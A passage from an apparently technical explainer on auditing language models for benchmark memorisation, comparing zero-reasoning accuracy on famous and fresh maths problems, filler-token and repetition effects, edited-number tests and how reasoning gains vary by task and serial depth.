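GPT-4o's gap is inside GPT-5.1's interval on both benchmarks. If GPT-5.1's true gap were as large as the one measured for GPT-4o, the audit would have given a p-value below 0.05 about 70% of the time on GSM8K and about 80% on MATH-500. For a gap half that size, the chance is 30% to 40%. The audit is therefore moderately good evidence against heavy memorisation but poor evidence against a small amount.

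The scores, high for one model and low for the other, are not enough to conclude that OpenAI cleaned up its data between the two. A significant result for one model and a non-significant result for another do not show that the models differ. Showing that requires comparing the gaps directly, which Lan and colleagues did not do. The gaps differ by 1.4 points on GSM8K and 3.1 on MATH-500. If we treat the two models' results as independent, these differences are about 0.9 and 1.3 times the typical chance variation, so neither is significant. The models answered the same questions, so the true chance variation may be somewhat smaller, but we would need the paired results for both models to know by how much.

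The MATH-500 gap also shrank mainly because GPT-5.1 did better on the new questions in the reference set, where it beat GPT-4o by 4.7 points, compared with 1.6 on the originals. We would expect this if GPT-5.1 were better at calculating without written steps and had fewer stored answers to the originals, though chance could produce the same pattern.

A larger audit could settle whether the two models differ. If the true difference between their gaps is three points, an audit of about 2,000 questions would detect it 80% of the time, and MATH's full test split has 5,000. The auditor would need to use the same model versions as Lan and colleagues, who do not specify which version of GPT-4o they tested. OpenAI lists at least two dated versions for developers, from August and November 2024.

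### Running the test on current models

Reasoning was easy to turn off in GPT-5.1, but that is no longer true of all OpenAI's models. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6*, its guide for developers, lists which models in the GPT-6 family accept a reasoning effort of "none":

| Model | Accepts "none" |
|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | No |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | No |
| GPT-6 Sol | Yes |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | Yes |
| GPT-6 Luna | Yes |

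GPT-6 Astra is the most capable of these models, so its benchmark scores attract the most attention, but an outsider can't force it to answer at once. A newer version can also lose the option, as GPT-6.1 Sol did. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol in November 2026. *GPT‑6.2 Astra and GPT‑6.2 Sol* (Willison, 2026) compares them with their predecessors at the "high", "xhigh" and "max" settings, whereas this test needs "none". For any new model, an auditor can send a request with "none" and see whether the service accepts it.

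A service may accept the setting without following it. APIYI, a reseller of access to AI models, tried "none" on GPT-6 Astra through three routes. OpenAI's own service refused the request, Microsoft's Azure accepted it, and the third route changed the setting to "medium" without notice. The test was small, but an auditor who used the third route without checking the reasoning-token counts would have mistaken fully reasoned answers for immediate ones. Official documentation can also be unreliable. *reasoning_effort*, a post on Google's developer forum, reports that the older Gemini 3 Flash rejected the documented setting "minimal" and listed "none" among the values it would accept.

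For models that don't support "none", OpenAI recommends "low". Even a little reasoning is enough for most school word problems, which makes "low" unsuitable for a zero-step test. A low Contamination Confidence would then mean almost nothing, but a high one would still be informative, since the model would have done better on the originals even though it could reason about both sets.

The auditor could instead keep only the replies with a reported count of zero reasoning tokens. But if the model controls when it reasons, those replies will mostly be to questions that are easy for it. This creates the same problem as dropping replies that break the instruction, probably on a much larger scale.

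The models that do accept "none" can return token probabilities, which is an advantage over the GPT-4o and GPT-5.1 audit. These probabilities are available only with reasoning off, since OpenAI tells developers to remove requests for them whenever reasoning is on. An auditor of GPT-6 Luna could therefore try a version of the first-token score, which needs far fewer questions than accuracy. The service returns probabilities only for the most likely tokens at each position, so the auditor would still miss a correct answer with a very low probability.

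However, results for GPT-6 Luna would be limited evidence about GPT-6 Astra. Even if the two models trained on much of the same text, a smaller model usually memorises less of it, so Astra could be contaminated even if Luna showed no gap. A large gap in Luna would be more useful, because it would suggest that the benchmark was in data that OpenAI may also have used for the larger model.

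## Claude Opus 4.5 on famous and lesser-known competition problems

An auditor without a reference set can still check whether a model's zero-step answers get worse as the questions get harder. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, used this check in December 2025 while measuring how much mathematics language models can do without writing out their reasoning.

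In *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens or problem repeats*, Greenblatt (2025) needed problems the models had not memorised. He first considered three famous sources: MATH, past AIME papers and past papers from the AMC, the American contests that students must do well in to qualify for AIME. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, answering immediately, got 80 to 90% of these problems right, and its accuracy did not seem to depend on their difficulty. Greenblatt called this "pretty strong evidence for contamination" and collected 907 lesser-known problems instead. Opus 4.5 got 45.2% of those right, and its accuracy fell smoothly as the problems got harder.

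The scores alone are suspicious, because a model relying on ability should not do far better on harder problems. A typical AIME problem rates 8 on the ten-point difficulty scale that Greenblatt used, while many of the 907 problems need only basic algebra and some arithmetic.

### Why memorisation flattens the line

If a model works out its answers internally, a problem with more steps gives it more chances to fail. Recalling a stored answer takes no more work for a hard problem than for an easy one. Accuracy without chain-of-thought reasoning should therefore fall as difficulty rises for a clean model, and fall less for a contaminated one.

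Suppose a model has memorised a share *m* of the problems at every level of difficulty. Without any memorisation, it would solve a share *a*(*d*) of the problems at difficulty *d*. Then

accuracy at difficulty *d* = *m* + (1 − *m*) · *a*(*d*)

Memorisation raises the whole line and multiplies its slope by 1 − *m*. Here is an invented example:

| Share memorised | Easy | Medium | Hard | Drop from easy to hard |
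|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80% | 50% | 20% | 60 points |
| 30% | 86% | 65% | 44% | 42 points |
| 70% | 94% | 85% | 76% | 18 points |
| 90% | 98% | 95% | 92% | 6 points |

The check works best for heavy contamination. A model that has memorised 30% of the problems still drops by 42 points, and an auditor who doesn't know how far it would drop without memorisation has no reason to find that unusual.

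Even with 70% memorised, the line in this example is not flat. A flat line at 80 to 90% would require another factor, such as the model having memorised more of the hard problems than the easy ones. That is plausible for contests, since people discuss the hardest problems most. Greenblatt gives no separate figures for the three sources, so the actual line may also have sloped slightly.

### Rating the difficulty

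The difficulty check needs no new questions, so nobody has to write any or match their difficulty to the originals. It does require a difficulty rating for each problem, and bad ratings flatten the line of accuracy against difficulty, just as contamination does. If the ratings were random, even an uncontaminated model would do equally well at every level.

Greenblatt had Opus 4.5 rate the problems' difficulty on the ten-point scale and estimate how many minutes a typical AIME qualifier would need for each. This is risky because a model may underrate the difficulty of a problem it has memorised. But Opus 4.5 also rated the 907 problems and solved a smaller share of the ones it rated harder, so its ratings do contain some information about difficulty.

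An auditor could avoid the risk by using difficulty ratings from another source. MATH comes with five difficulty levels. *Spontaneous reasoning reorders language models' gains from chain-of-thought* (Ariel, Hadad and colleagues, 2026) measures a question's difficulty for one model by how often other models get it wrong when forced to answer immediately. This method needs only the models' output, but a question that all the models have memorised would look easy.

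A line can also look flat because the problems are all too easy or all too hard for the model, or because the model reasons in its replies when it shouldn't. Ariel and colleagues asked 29 open-weight models for only the final answer. On GSM8K and MATH-500, 43% of the replies ran past 16 tokens, and most of those long replies contained reasoning. Each extra 10 points of difficulty multiplied the odds of a long reply by 1.11, so a 60-point increase would raise a 40% rate of long replies to about 55%. The extra reasoning would lift accuracy most on the hardest problems, which makes a clean model look contaminated.

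Greenblatt kept Opus 4.5 from writing out its reasoning by starting its reply with "Answer:". Baherwani, Goldstein and Panda (2026) tested this method in *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought*. About 60% of Opus 4.5's replies contained reasoning when they asked it to count before answering, compared with at most 0.3% when they wrote the start of the answer themselves.

### How clean the 907 problems are

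About 600 of the problems come from MATHCOUNTS, an American middle-school competition, and about 250 from Hungarian high-school contests. About 40 more come from a recent HMMT, a tournament run by Harvard and MIT students, which took place after the model's training cutoff.

Greenblatt's best guess is that most of the problems in the set are in the training data, but usually without the answer beside them. Some probably appear with their answers, and others may closely resemble problems the model has memorised. He is fairly confident the set isn't strongly contaminated, but thinks contamination could still affect his results.

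His main evidence is that success fell with difficulty within each source, and that the sources differed little at the same difficulty. The HMMT problems matter most because the model can't have trained on them. But with only 40 problems, chance typically shifts the score by about eight points, so this comparison could reveal only heavy memorisation in the other sources.

If the model has memorised some of the 907 problems, its score without memorisation would be below 45%. That would make the contrast with the famous contests even larger, so it wouldn't weaken the case that the famous contests are contaminated. But the 45% would be a less reliable measure of what the model can work out.

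The answer key has errors too. Opus 4.5 extracted most of the problems from PDF files with little checking, and Greenblatt expects fewer than 98% of the answers to be right. These errors can't explain the low score without reasoning, because Opus 4.5 reached 90.6% when it could reason first, and 97.6% on problems it rated 3 or lower. The gap between its scores with and without reasoning is therefore 45 points on the 907 problems. On the famous contests, the gap can't be more than 20 points, since the model gets at least 80% right without reasoning.

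### Arithmetic that no model can have memorised

To test latent computation without any risk of contamination, Greenblatt generated 3,000 arithmetic expressions at random. Each has five to seven operations on whole numbers between −99 and 99. One example is

(77 − −56) − (−65 − (((−35 × 23) // 30) × −68))

where // means "divide and round down". Written out, −35 × 23 is −805, which becomes −27 after the division and 1,836 after the next multiplication. The second bracket is then −1,901, the first is 133, and the answer is 2,034. Six numbers alone can be chosen in about 62 trillion ways, before counting the operations and brackets, so a model can't have stored the answers to a random sample.

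Opus 4.5 got 46 to 47% of these problems right without writing any steps. Luck explains little of this, since the much weaker GPT-3.5 got only 6.7%. Opus 4.5 must have worked out most of its correct answers internally, so a correct answer without written steps is not by itself evidence that the model memorized it.

Models can also combine facts this way. In *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024), Balesni, Korbak and Evans taught models invented facts and asked questions that each required two facts. The models failed when both facts were invented but could succeed when one was invented and the other was real. Memorisation can't explain those successes. In *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent (no-CoT) reasoning* (2026), Greenblatt used only real facts, in unlikely combinations such as who won the Nobel Prize in Literature in the year numbered 1900 plus the atomic number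 of rubidium. Google's Gemini 3 Pro got 46% of these two-step questions right. Its reasoning can't be switched off, so he counted any reply that came with reasoning as wrong, though some reasoning may have gone unreported.

### Why repeating the question helps

Opus 4.5 did better on the arithmetic when the prompt contained each expression more than once. Its accuracy rose from 46.2% with one copy to 55.1% with two and 60.4% with ten. Adding filler (meaningless text after the question) had a similar effect. On a smaller sample, a count from 1 to 100 raised accuracy from 46.8% to 58.7%.

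One reason is that a transformer processing a word can use the words before it but not those after it. Leviathan, Kalman and Matias (2025), in *Prompt Repetition Improves Non-Reasoning LLMs*, point out that a second copy of the question removes this limit, because every word in it comes after a complete first copy.

Filler contains no information about the question, so it must help by giving the network more computation. The network does a separate set of calculations at every token, and later tokens can use the results, so more tokens between the question and the answer provide more places to work out and store intermediate values. The extra tokens don't add layers, though. A result that forms in layer 30 at one token is available only to higher layers at later tokens, so a long enough chain of dependent steps still needs more layers than the network has. Written reasoning avoids this limit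 because each written number re-enters the network at the first layer.

Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks (2026), in *Reading Between the Dots*, observed this process inside two open-weight models, DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2. When a question asked for a sum such as the atomic number of tungsten plus the atomic number of carbon, they could read the first number from the network's internal state at the first few filler tokens and the second at later ones. The sum appeared in the last layers just before the answer. In a simpler task with one fact and one given number, they copied the internal state at the filler tokens from one question to another. With 100 dots as filler, DeepSeek V3 then gave the other question's answer 13% of the time, so the model was using what it had stored there.

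Extra computation doesn't explain every gain from filler. Baherwani and colleagues found that counting filler raised the accuracy of the open model Qwen3-235B on four-digit multiplication from 57.3% to 60.9% with no worked examples in the prompt. The gain remained when they blocked the filler tokens from attending to the question, so the model can't have been using those tokens to work on it.

Greenblatt's tests on the competition problems show that the filler itself improved Opus 4.5's accuracy, rather than the promise of "extra space to process the problem" making the model try harder. Counting to 300 had raised accuracy from 45.2% to about 51%. Accuracy was 45.8% when the prompt promised filler but included none, 50.4% when it included filler without explaining it, and 51.1% when it called the filler a distraction.

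### Why both sets need the same prompt

Repeating each competition problem five times raised Opus 4.5's accuracy from 45.2% to 51.2%. This 6-point gain is larger than the 5.1-point accuracy gap that was fairly strong evidence of GPT-4o's contamination on MATH-500. If an auditor repeated the original questions but not the reference questions, a clean model could show a reference gap of 6 points. With 907 questions, that gap would give the clean model a Contamination Confidence above 0.9999.

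The size of the effect depends on the model and the task. These are some of Greenblatt's results:

| | Arithmetic, once | Arithmetic, 10 times | Competition, once | Competition, 5 times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 53.2% | 68.3% | 47.1% | 53.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 46.8% | 59.8% | 45.2% | 51.2% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 44.0% | 54.7% | 37.0% | 42.3% |
| GPT-5.2 | 25.0% | 33.3% | 27.0% | 31.0% |
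| DeepSeek V3 | 16.7% | 17.2% | 28.2% | 29.8% |
| Qwen3-235B | 16.2% | 15.5% | 31.6% | 35.8% |
| GPT-5.1 | 15.7% | 13.5% | 20.9% | 20.3% |
| GPT-4o | 15.0% | 14.3% | 19.2% | 19.1% |

Repetition did not help GPT-4o or GPT-5.1, and it may have made GPT-5.1 slightly worse at the arithmetic. The two models are also about equally good at calculating without steps. These results give little support to the idea that GPT-5.1 did better than GPT-4o on the MATH-500 reference questions because of stronger latent computation, although differences of one or two points are too small to settle the question.

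However, an auditor can't assume GPT-4o never benefits from repetition. Leviathan and colleagues tested it and six other models on seven benchmarks, asking them not to reason, and found that repetition improved accuracy for every model. Some of their tasks suit repetition especially well, such as finding the 25th name in a list. Padding the prompt with full stops did not help, which fits Greenblatt's finding that GPT-4o gains nothing from filler. Evidence on smaller models is mixed. Greenblatt's weakest models gained little from filler, but *Expanding Computation Spaces of LLMs at Inference Time* (2025) reports that it helped open models with 1.7 to 32 billion parameters, with larger gains for the smaller ones.

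Besides repetition, the prompts for the two sets of questions can differ in less obvious ways. Three hundred words of meaningless Latin helped Opus 4.5 as much as counting did, so a long formatting instruction after the question might also help. On multiplication, Baherwani and colleagues found a gain of 8.9 points when the filler came after the question and 1.6 points when it came before. Worked examples also matter. On questions that asked for the sum of two facts, giving Opus 4.5 five copies of the question raised its accuracy from 64.7% to 84.7% when the prompt contained no examples.

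The method of preventing reasoning can matter even more. Ariel and colleagues tested Alibaba's Qwen4-Max on 398 MATH-500 questions with its reasoning mode off. The reasoning gap was 2.7 points when they only asked for the final answer, and 16.0 points when they started the answer themselves and cut it off after 16 tokens. The smaller gap could suggest that the model had memorised nearly everything it could solve. Forcing the answer also makes the exact wording of the request matter less. Across six versions of the request, the average forced accuracy of the open-weight models stayed between 22.8% and 25.1%.

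### Newer models

Baherwani and colleagues repeated the arithmetic test in 2026 with 1,000 new expressions and several newer models:

| | No filler | Counting to 100 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 99.8% | 99.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 61.7% | 91.7% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 51.0% | 61.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 45.8% | 57.0% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 23.4% | 22.8% |
| GPT-5.2 | 23.2% | 26.2% |

The results for Opus 4.5 are close to Greenblatt's, but the 30-point gain for Opus 4.6 is misleading. Users can't write the start of Opus 4.6's replies, and the model often reasoned despite the instructions. Baherwani and colleagues discarded those replies, which left mostly problems the model found easy. The margin of error they give for the 91.7% implies that only about 80 of the 1,000 replies remained.

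GPT-5.5's service doesn't let users write the start of the model's reply either, but the margins of error imply that most of its replies were counted, so discarded replies can't explain its score. Unless the model used hidden reasoning even with reasoning switched off, it can carry out five to seven operations internally with almost no mistakes.

This model is so good at latent computation that its zero-step answers to school word problems can fail to reveal memorisation, just as full-reasoning answers do. Its accuracy will also hardly fall as those problems get harder. An auditor would need to compare famous problems with new ones of the same rated difficulty, all hard enough that the model often fails without written steps.

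## Changing one number and checking whether the old answer returns

The tests so far count right answers, but wrong answers can also be informative. A model that has memorised a question may still give the old answer after someone changes the question. Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Large Reasoning Models Are (Not Yet) Multilingual Latent Reasoners*, looked for this in three models that could solve some school word problems without writing any reasoning.

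### Answering from shortened reasoning

The three models have 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters. DeepSeek made them by training Qwen2.5 models on reasoning written by its larger model R1, a process called distillation. The test was MGSM, which consists of 250 GSM8K questions in English and ten other languages. These include languages with plenty of training text, such as French and Chinese, and "low-resource" languages with much less, such as Swahili and Telugu.

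Liu and colleagues had each model write out its full reasoning. They then kept only the first 10%, 20% and so on of the sentences, or none, and added "The answer is:" so that the model had to reply with a number. A model that gets the answer from a short piece of reasoning may have worked out the rest internally, or it may have copied the answer from that piece, so they checked whether the answer already appeared there.

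This check matters for some models, such as Nemotron-32B, which is also built on Qwen2.5 and often writes the answer in the first fifth of its reasoning and then keeps going. In English, averaged over all cut-off points, the answer was already visible for 82% of the questions Nemotron got right, compared with 25% for the 32B DeepSeek model.

With no reasoning, accuracy on one try was about 20% in English, French and Chinese. Those correct answers could come from latent computation or from memory. Liu and colleagues' "latent reasoning score" can't distinguish the two, because it counts any correct answer that doesn't yet appear in the visible reasoning, including a recalled one. Accuracy of 20% isn't suspicious in itself, since Qwen2.5-Math got 23% on GSM1K, which it cannot have memorised.

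### The edited questions

To separate the two explanations, Liu and colleagues took the questions that each model had solved without reasoning in at least one of ten tries. A program then raised one number in each question, usually by one or two, skipping years, fractions and ordinals such as "3rd". In the earlier books question, 80 pages to the inch might become 81, which changes the answer from 160 to 162.

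The model had ten tries at each edited question, and a question counted as a match if any try gave the old answer. Liu and colleagues ran the test both without reasoning and with the model free to write new reasoning. The last column of this table comes from a separate check, in which Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash answered both versions of each question once.

| Old answer returned | No reasoning | With reasoning | Gemini gave the same answer to both versions |
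|---|---|---|---|
| English, 7B | 31% | 25% | 7% |
| English, 14B | 27% | 16% | 7% |
| English, 32B | 32% | 20% | 10% |
| Swahili, 7B | 52% | 19% | 16% |
| Swahili, 14B | 47% | 22% | 6% |
| Swahili, 32B | 37% | 22% | 9% |

All three models gave the old answer less often with reasoning, in all 11 languages. Without reasoning, the differences between the models in English are too small to interpret, because chance would typically move each figure by about three points even if all 250 questions had qualified for the test.

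The Swahili results are hard to explain by memorisation. The web contains far more copies of these questions in English, so a model that recalls answers should do so at least as often in English. A more likely explanation is how the questions were selected. The 7B model solves few questions in Swahili, so lucky guesses probably make up a larger share of the ones that qualified. If a model guesses a common small number because it hasn't understood the question, it may well guess the same number after the edit.

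### Why a returned answer is more specific than a drop in accuracy

A drop in accuracy doesn't show which wrong answers a model gave, so tests based on it rely on the assumption that the altered questions are similar to the originals, as *Does Data Contamination Detection Work (Well) for LLMs?* (2024) points out. Harder questions would cause more mistakes, but there is no obvious reason those mistakes would match the old answers.

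*MGSM-Pro* (2026) reports that changing the digits in MGSM questions lowers accuracy more in low-resource languages. Models' weaker understanding of those languages could cause the larger drop even without contamination.

The returned-answer test is also cheap. The auditor needs to know that the answer has changed, but not what it has changed to.

However, a model that has memorised a problem can fail an edited version without giving the old answer. In *MATH-Perturb*, Huang, Guo and colleagues (2025) edited 279 of the hardest MATH problems, 164 of them from the training split, so that every answer changed. They let 18 models reason and gave them one try at each problem. After simple edits that kept the method of solution, MetaMath-13B's accuracy on the training-split problems fell from 32% to 7%, a net loss of 41 correct answers. On the test-split problems, it rose slightly, from 5% to 8%.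 This pattern suggests that the model had learned the training questions. Yet MetaMath-13B gave the old answer to only 13 of the 279 edited problems, so most of the lost correct answers must have been replaced by other wrong answers.

### Unchanged answers, near misses and ten tries

Liu and colleagues acknowledge that, based on the check with Gemini, about 10% of the edited questions kept their original answer. This can happen if the edited number doesn't affect the result. For the 32B model in English, these questions could account for up to 10 of the 32 points without reasoning and half of the 20 points with it. For the 7B model in Swahili, they could account for nearly all the matches with reasoning. The correction is approximate because Gemini may have overlooked some edits or recalled some answers.

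Because the edits are small, a model can also return the old answer without having memorised it. A model that can only estimate the answer to the edited books question might round 81 to 80 and say 160. Changing 80 to 110 would avoid this, because the new answer would be 220, and a reasonable estimate would not be 160. Small answers are also easy to guess by chance, and 15% of MGSM's answers have a single digit.

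Ten tries make such coincidences much more likely to count. If a model has a probability *q* of giving the old answer on each try, and the tries are independent, the probability of at least one match is

1 − (1 − *q*)¹⁰

The chance of seeing the old answer at least once in ten tries reaches 31% when *q*, the chance of seeing it on each try, is only 3.6%. Suppose we test two models on 100 edited questions. One has memorised 31 of the old answers and returns them every time, while the other has memorised none and returns each old answer by chance in 3.6% of its tries. Both score 31%, but the first gives the old answer in 310 of its 1,000 replies and the second in about 36. Counting how many of the ten tries return the old answer would therefore distinguish the two models, but Liu and colleagues report only whether it appeared at all.

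A model could plausibly give the old answer by chance a few percent of the time. In Huang and colleagues' test, the models gave the old answer to between 0% and 4.7% of the problems with simple edits. Qwen2.5-Math did so for 6 of the 279, or 2.2%. If it had a 2.2% chance of doing so on each try at every problem, it would give the old answer at least once in ten tries on about 20% of them, the same as the 32B DeepSeek model's figure with reasoning. Huang and colleagues used much harder problems, so this comparison shows only how strongly the number of tries can affect the result.

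*GeoLaux* (2025), a geometry benchmark, reports that models almost never gave the old answers after the numbers in 159 of its problems were changed, and concludes that the benchmark had not leaked. That conclusion is too strong, because a model that can work out the new answer will usually give it whether or not it has memorized the old one.

The same method can work outside mathematics, but chance matches may be more common there. *LastingBench* (2025) rewrote questions about written passages to contradict the originals. Claude 3 Haiku still gave the original answer to 40% of the rewritten questions from HotpotQA, a benchmark whose questions require combining several facts. *LastingBench* attributes such results to memorised answers. But a passage usually contains only a few names or dates that could answer a question, so a model that misunderstands the question has a good chance of choosing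 the original answer.

### When the model overlooks the edit

A model may also return the old answer because it solves the old question again. Huang and colleagues give an example from their harder edits, which change how the problem must be solved. In the original problem, ten people sit at a round table and three are picked at random. The probability that those three were sitting together is 1/12. The new version also requires the second of three presenters to sit between the other two, which lowers the probability to 1/36. Claude 3.5 Sonnet sometimes reduced this to the original problem, reasoned through it and answered 1/12.

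Huang and colleagues compared the models' replies to the two versions and concluded that the models gave the old answer more often because they ignored or misunderstood the change than because they recited training text. Familiarity with the original problem may have caused the mistake, but a model that works out 1/12 again hasn't necessarily memorized that answer.

Written reasoning doesn't always stop a model from returning to the old answer. *Reasoning Model is Stubborn* (2025) describes a version of the Fibonacci rabbit puzzle in which the rabbits are permanently infertile, so their number never changes. A model without written reasoning answered correctly. A reasoning model treated the infertility as temporary and gave the familiar growing sequence.

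The model might also assume that the change is a typing error. Yan, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Recitation over Reasoning*, tested this with 158 pairs of Chinese text problems. In one pair, two cars drive towards each other in the original and away from each other in the new version, so they never meet. On average, models scored 52 points lower on the changed problems. Telling them that the problems were correct and to follow the literal wording recovered only about five points, so this assumption explains little of the drop.

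Yan and colleagues did not allow edits that only changed numbers, because they thought models handled those well. Models may therefore overlook fewer edits in Liu and colleagues' test. An auditor could still add the instruction about literal wording, but would have to use it with the original questions too, because the instruction reduced Gemini 2.0 Pro's score on Yan and colleagues' original problems from 82 to 44.

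### Whether the models recomputed the answers

Liu and colleagues conclude that the models have memorised some answers but "largely recompute solutions". Their main evidence is that the old answer did not return for about 70% of the edited questions. But a model that stops giving the old answer hasn't necessarily calculated the new one. For the books question, the possible replies would mean different things:

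| Reply after 80 becomes 81 | Possible explanations |
|---|---|
| 162 | The model calculated the new answer |
| 160 | It recalled the old answer, estimated, or overlooked the edit |
| Any other number | It failed to calculate the new answer, and may or may not have memorised the old one |

Liu and colleagues report only how often the old answer returned, so their results combine the first and last rows. To show that the models recompute, they would need to report how often the new answer was right.

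The last row also weakens the claim that the match rates are an upper bound on memorisation. Changing a number can prevent a model from recalling a stored answer, and the Zero-CoT Probe relies on this effect. A model could have memorised many of the questions in the last row, and the match rate would include none of them.

Their other evidence is that the models usually still got the questions right after Gemini had reworded them without changing the numbers:

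| Correct in at least one of ten tries | No reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| English, 7B | 70% | 100% |
| English, 14B | 86% | 100% |
| English, 32B | 81% | 99% |
| Swahili, 7B | 45% | 35% |
| Swahili, 14B | 55% | 69% |
| Swahili, 32B | 83% | 92% |

The models may be more robust to rewording than these figures suggest. Every question in the test had already been solved at least once in ten tries, sometimes by luck. A question that a model gets right 10% of the time has only a 65% chance of being solved at least once in ten new tries, even with the same wording. Liu and colleagues don't report a repeat of the original questions, so we can't tell how much of the shortfall from 100% is due to rewording.

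But robustness to rewording is only weak evidence that a model calculates its answers. It is evidence against memory that depends on the exact wording, the kind Liu and colleagues say they are ruling out. However, most of the memorised answers that Lan and colleagues detected in Qwen2.5-Math, a relative of these models, stayed the same when the questions were reworded, so a model can also pass this test by recall.

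The better evidence for latent computation comes from questions that the models cannot have memorised, such as GSM1K and the random arithmetic in the previous section. GSM1K would also be a useful control for the returned-answer test. An auditor could select GSM1K questions that the model solves without reasoning, make the same edits and count how often the old answers return. Since the model has not memorised those answers, the count would show how many matches to expect from estimates, lucky guesses and edits that don't change the correct answer. Only a higher rate on MGSM would point to memorisation.

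## Where the gap depends on the task: GSM8K, MATH, MMLU and ARC

A clean model can have a small reasoning gap because the questions don't need written steps. Kurtulush (2026), in *When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts*, measured how much the gap varies between kinds of question. The study has a single author, who publicly registered its hypotheses before collecting most of the data. Kurtulush tested each of three open-weight models on 800 questions per benchmark. Besides GSM8K and MATH, the benchmarks included MMLU, which has four-option questions in 57 subjects from elementary mathematics to law, and ARC-Challenge, which has multiple-choice science questions.

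| Accuracy without → with reasoning (gap) | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen2.5-32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 23.1 → 91.1 (68.0) | 13.8 → 73.6 (59.9) | 39.9 → 93.8 (53.9) |
| MATH | 16.8 → 84.3 (67.5) | 4.7 → 63.3 (58.6) | 31.9 → 87.3 (55.4) |
| MMLU | 74.1 → 78.7 (4.6) | 68.8 → 71.3 (2.5) | 82.0 → 84.4 (2.4) |
| ARC-Challenge | 90.5 → 90.5 (0.0) | 82.2 → 85.5 (3.3) | 94.5 → 95.2 (0.8) |

An auditor who took a small gap as a sign of contamination would suspect all three models on MMLU and ARC, and none of them on GSM8K or MATH. For Qwen2.5-7B, the auditor would miss some of the best evidence of contamination. Wu and colleagues found that the base version could reproduce the endings of a fifth of the MATH-500 questions, yet the instruction-trained version has a gap of 67.5 points on MATH.

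Kurtulush asked for direct answers and cut off the replies at 32 tokens, or 64 for MATH. That leaves room for a short calculation, so the models may have written a step or two before some of their answers. If so, the true gaps on GSM8K and MATH are larger than the measured ones.

### Serial depth

Kurtulush explains the pattern by serial depth, the number of operations that must be done in sequence because each needs the previous result. The books question has a depth of two if the model multiplies 12 by 80 and then divides by 6. The number of layers limits how many such operations the model can do before it answers, and writing down intermediate results lets it do more.

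A question that needs one fact has almost no serial depth. Suppose a question asks which gas plants take in from the air. A model could write "plants take in carbon dioxide" before choosing an option, but it must already have retrieved the fact to write that sentence, so writing it doesn't help. Comparing the fact with four options adds little depth, because the network can make the comparisons in parallel.

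To test this, Kurtulush sorted the questions by depth, using the number of calculator steps in GSM8K's worked solutions and the number of equations for MATH. These are the results for Qwen2.5-32B:

| | 1 step | 2–3 steps | 4–6 steps | 7 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **GSM8K** | | | | |
| Questions | 48 | 444 | 294 | 14 |
| Without reasoning | 54.2% | 53.8% | 18.0% | 7.1% |
| With reasoning | 97.9% | 94.8% | 91.5% | 92.9% |
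| **MATH** | | | | |
| Questions | 231 | 336 | 175 | 52 |
| Without reasoning | 45.5% | 31.0% | 21.7% | 15.4% |
| With reasoning | 88.3% | 88.4% | 85.1% | 82.7% |

Accuracy hardly depends on the number of steps when the model reasons first, but without reasoning, accuracy on GSM8K is two thirds lower on problems with four to six steps than on problems with two or three. The number of steps only roughly measures serial depth, since two steps in a three-step solution may not depend on each other. The figure for the longest GSM8K problems comes from one correct answer out of 14.

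The breakdown also limits how much of GSM8K the model can have memorised. If Qwen2.5-32B had memorised the same share of questions whatever the number of steps, that share could not be much above 18%, its accuracy on problems with four to six steps. This rules out heavy memorisation of the kind Greenblatt suspected for Claude Opus 4.5 on famous competitions, but not a moderate amount.

The idea of a depth limit comes from a theorem by Chen, Peng and Wu (2024), which provides less support than it might seem to. They prove that a transformer with *L* layers cannot carry out a certain task of *L* dependent steps if

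*H* · *d* · *p* ≤ *n*^(2^(−4*L*))

where *H* is the number of attention heads in each layer (the parts that move information between tokens), *d* is the size of each head, *p* is the numerical precision in bits and *n* is the length of the prompt. For Qwen2.5-7B, the left side is 28 × 128 × 16 = 57,344 and *L* is 28. The condition then holds only for prompts of at least 57,344^(2^112) tokens, a number with more than 10³⁴ digits. Kurtulush acknowledges this and treats the theorem as motivation. The case for serial depth as an explanation of these gaps therefore rests on the measurements.

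### Mathematics inside MMLU

Chain-of-thought reasoning was already known to help more with mathematics than with most other tasks. In *To CoT or Not to CoT?*, Sprague, Yin and colleagues (2024) collected 1,218 comparisons of answers with and without it from 110 papers. Reasoning added an average of 14.2 points for symbolic tasks (such as tracking objects or sorting words), 12.3 for mathematics and 6.9 for logic. For everything else, average accuracy was 56.1% without reasoning and 56.8% with it. Their own tests of 14 models on 20 datasets showed the same pattern.

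They also broke down the MMLU results. With reasoning, Llama 3.1 8B improved from 46.8% to 88.4% on elementary mathematics, but its score on the whole benchmark rose by only 5.5 points. The best predictor they found of whether reasoning would help was an equals sign in the question or in the model's written answer. For Llama 3.1 8B, about a tenth of the questions had one, and they accounted for 2.9 of the 5.5 points. The model therefore gained roughly 30 points on questions with an equals sign and 3 on the rest. These questions accounted for about 95% of the total gain for Llama 3.1 70B, which is the figure people usually quote, but the average across the 14 models was about 61%.

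The reasoning gap on MMLU varies so much by subject that an auditor can get almost any gap by choosing which subjects to test. Comparing gaps across models is safer than comparing gaps across benchmarks, but only if the models answer the same questions.

Another of their experiments supports the serial-depth explanation. A model might fail at word problems without reasoning because it doesn't know which calculations to do, or because it can't do them all at once. Sprague and colleagues had models write a plan for each GSM8K question, in the form of a short computer program with no results filled in, and then answer immediately:

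| GSM8K accuracy | Llama 3.1 8B | Llama 3.1 70B | GPT-4o mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate answer | 20.1% | 39.1% | 32.8% |
| Plan, then immediate answer | 19.6% | 42.2% | 39.3% |
| Plan, then worked steps | 78.7% | 94.7% | 92.0% |
| Ordinary reasoning | 86.4% | 96.1% | 94.2% |

The plan alone helped very little. Nearly all the improvement came from writing down the intermediate results.

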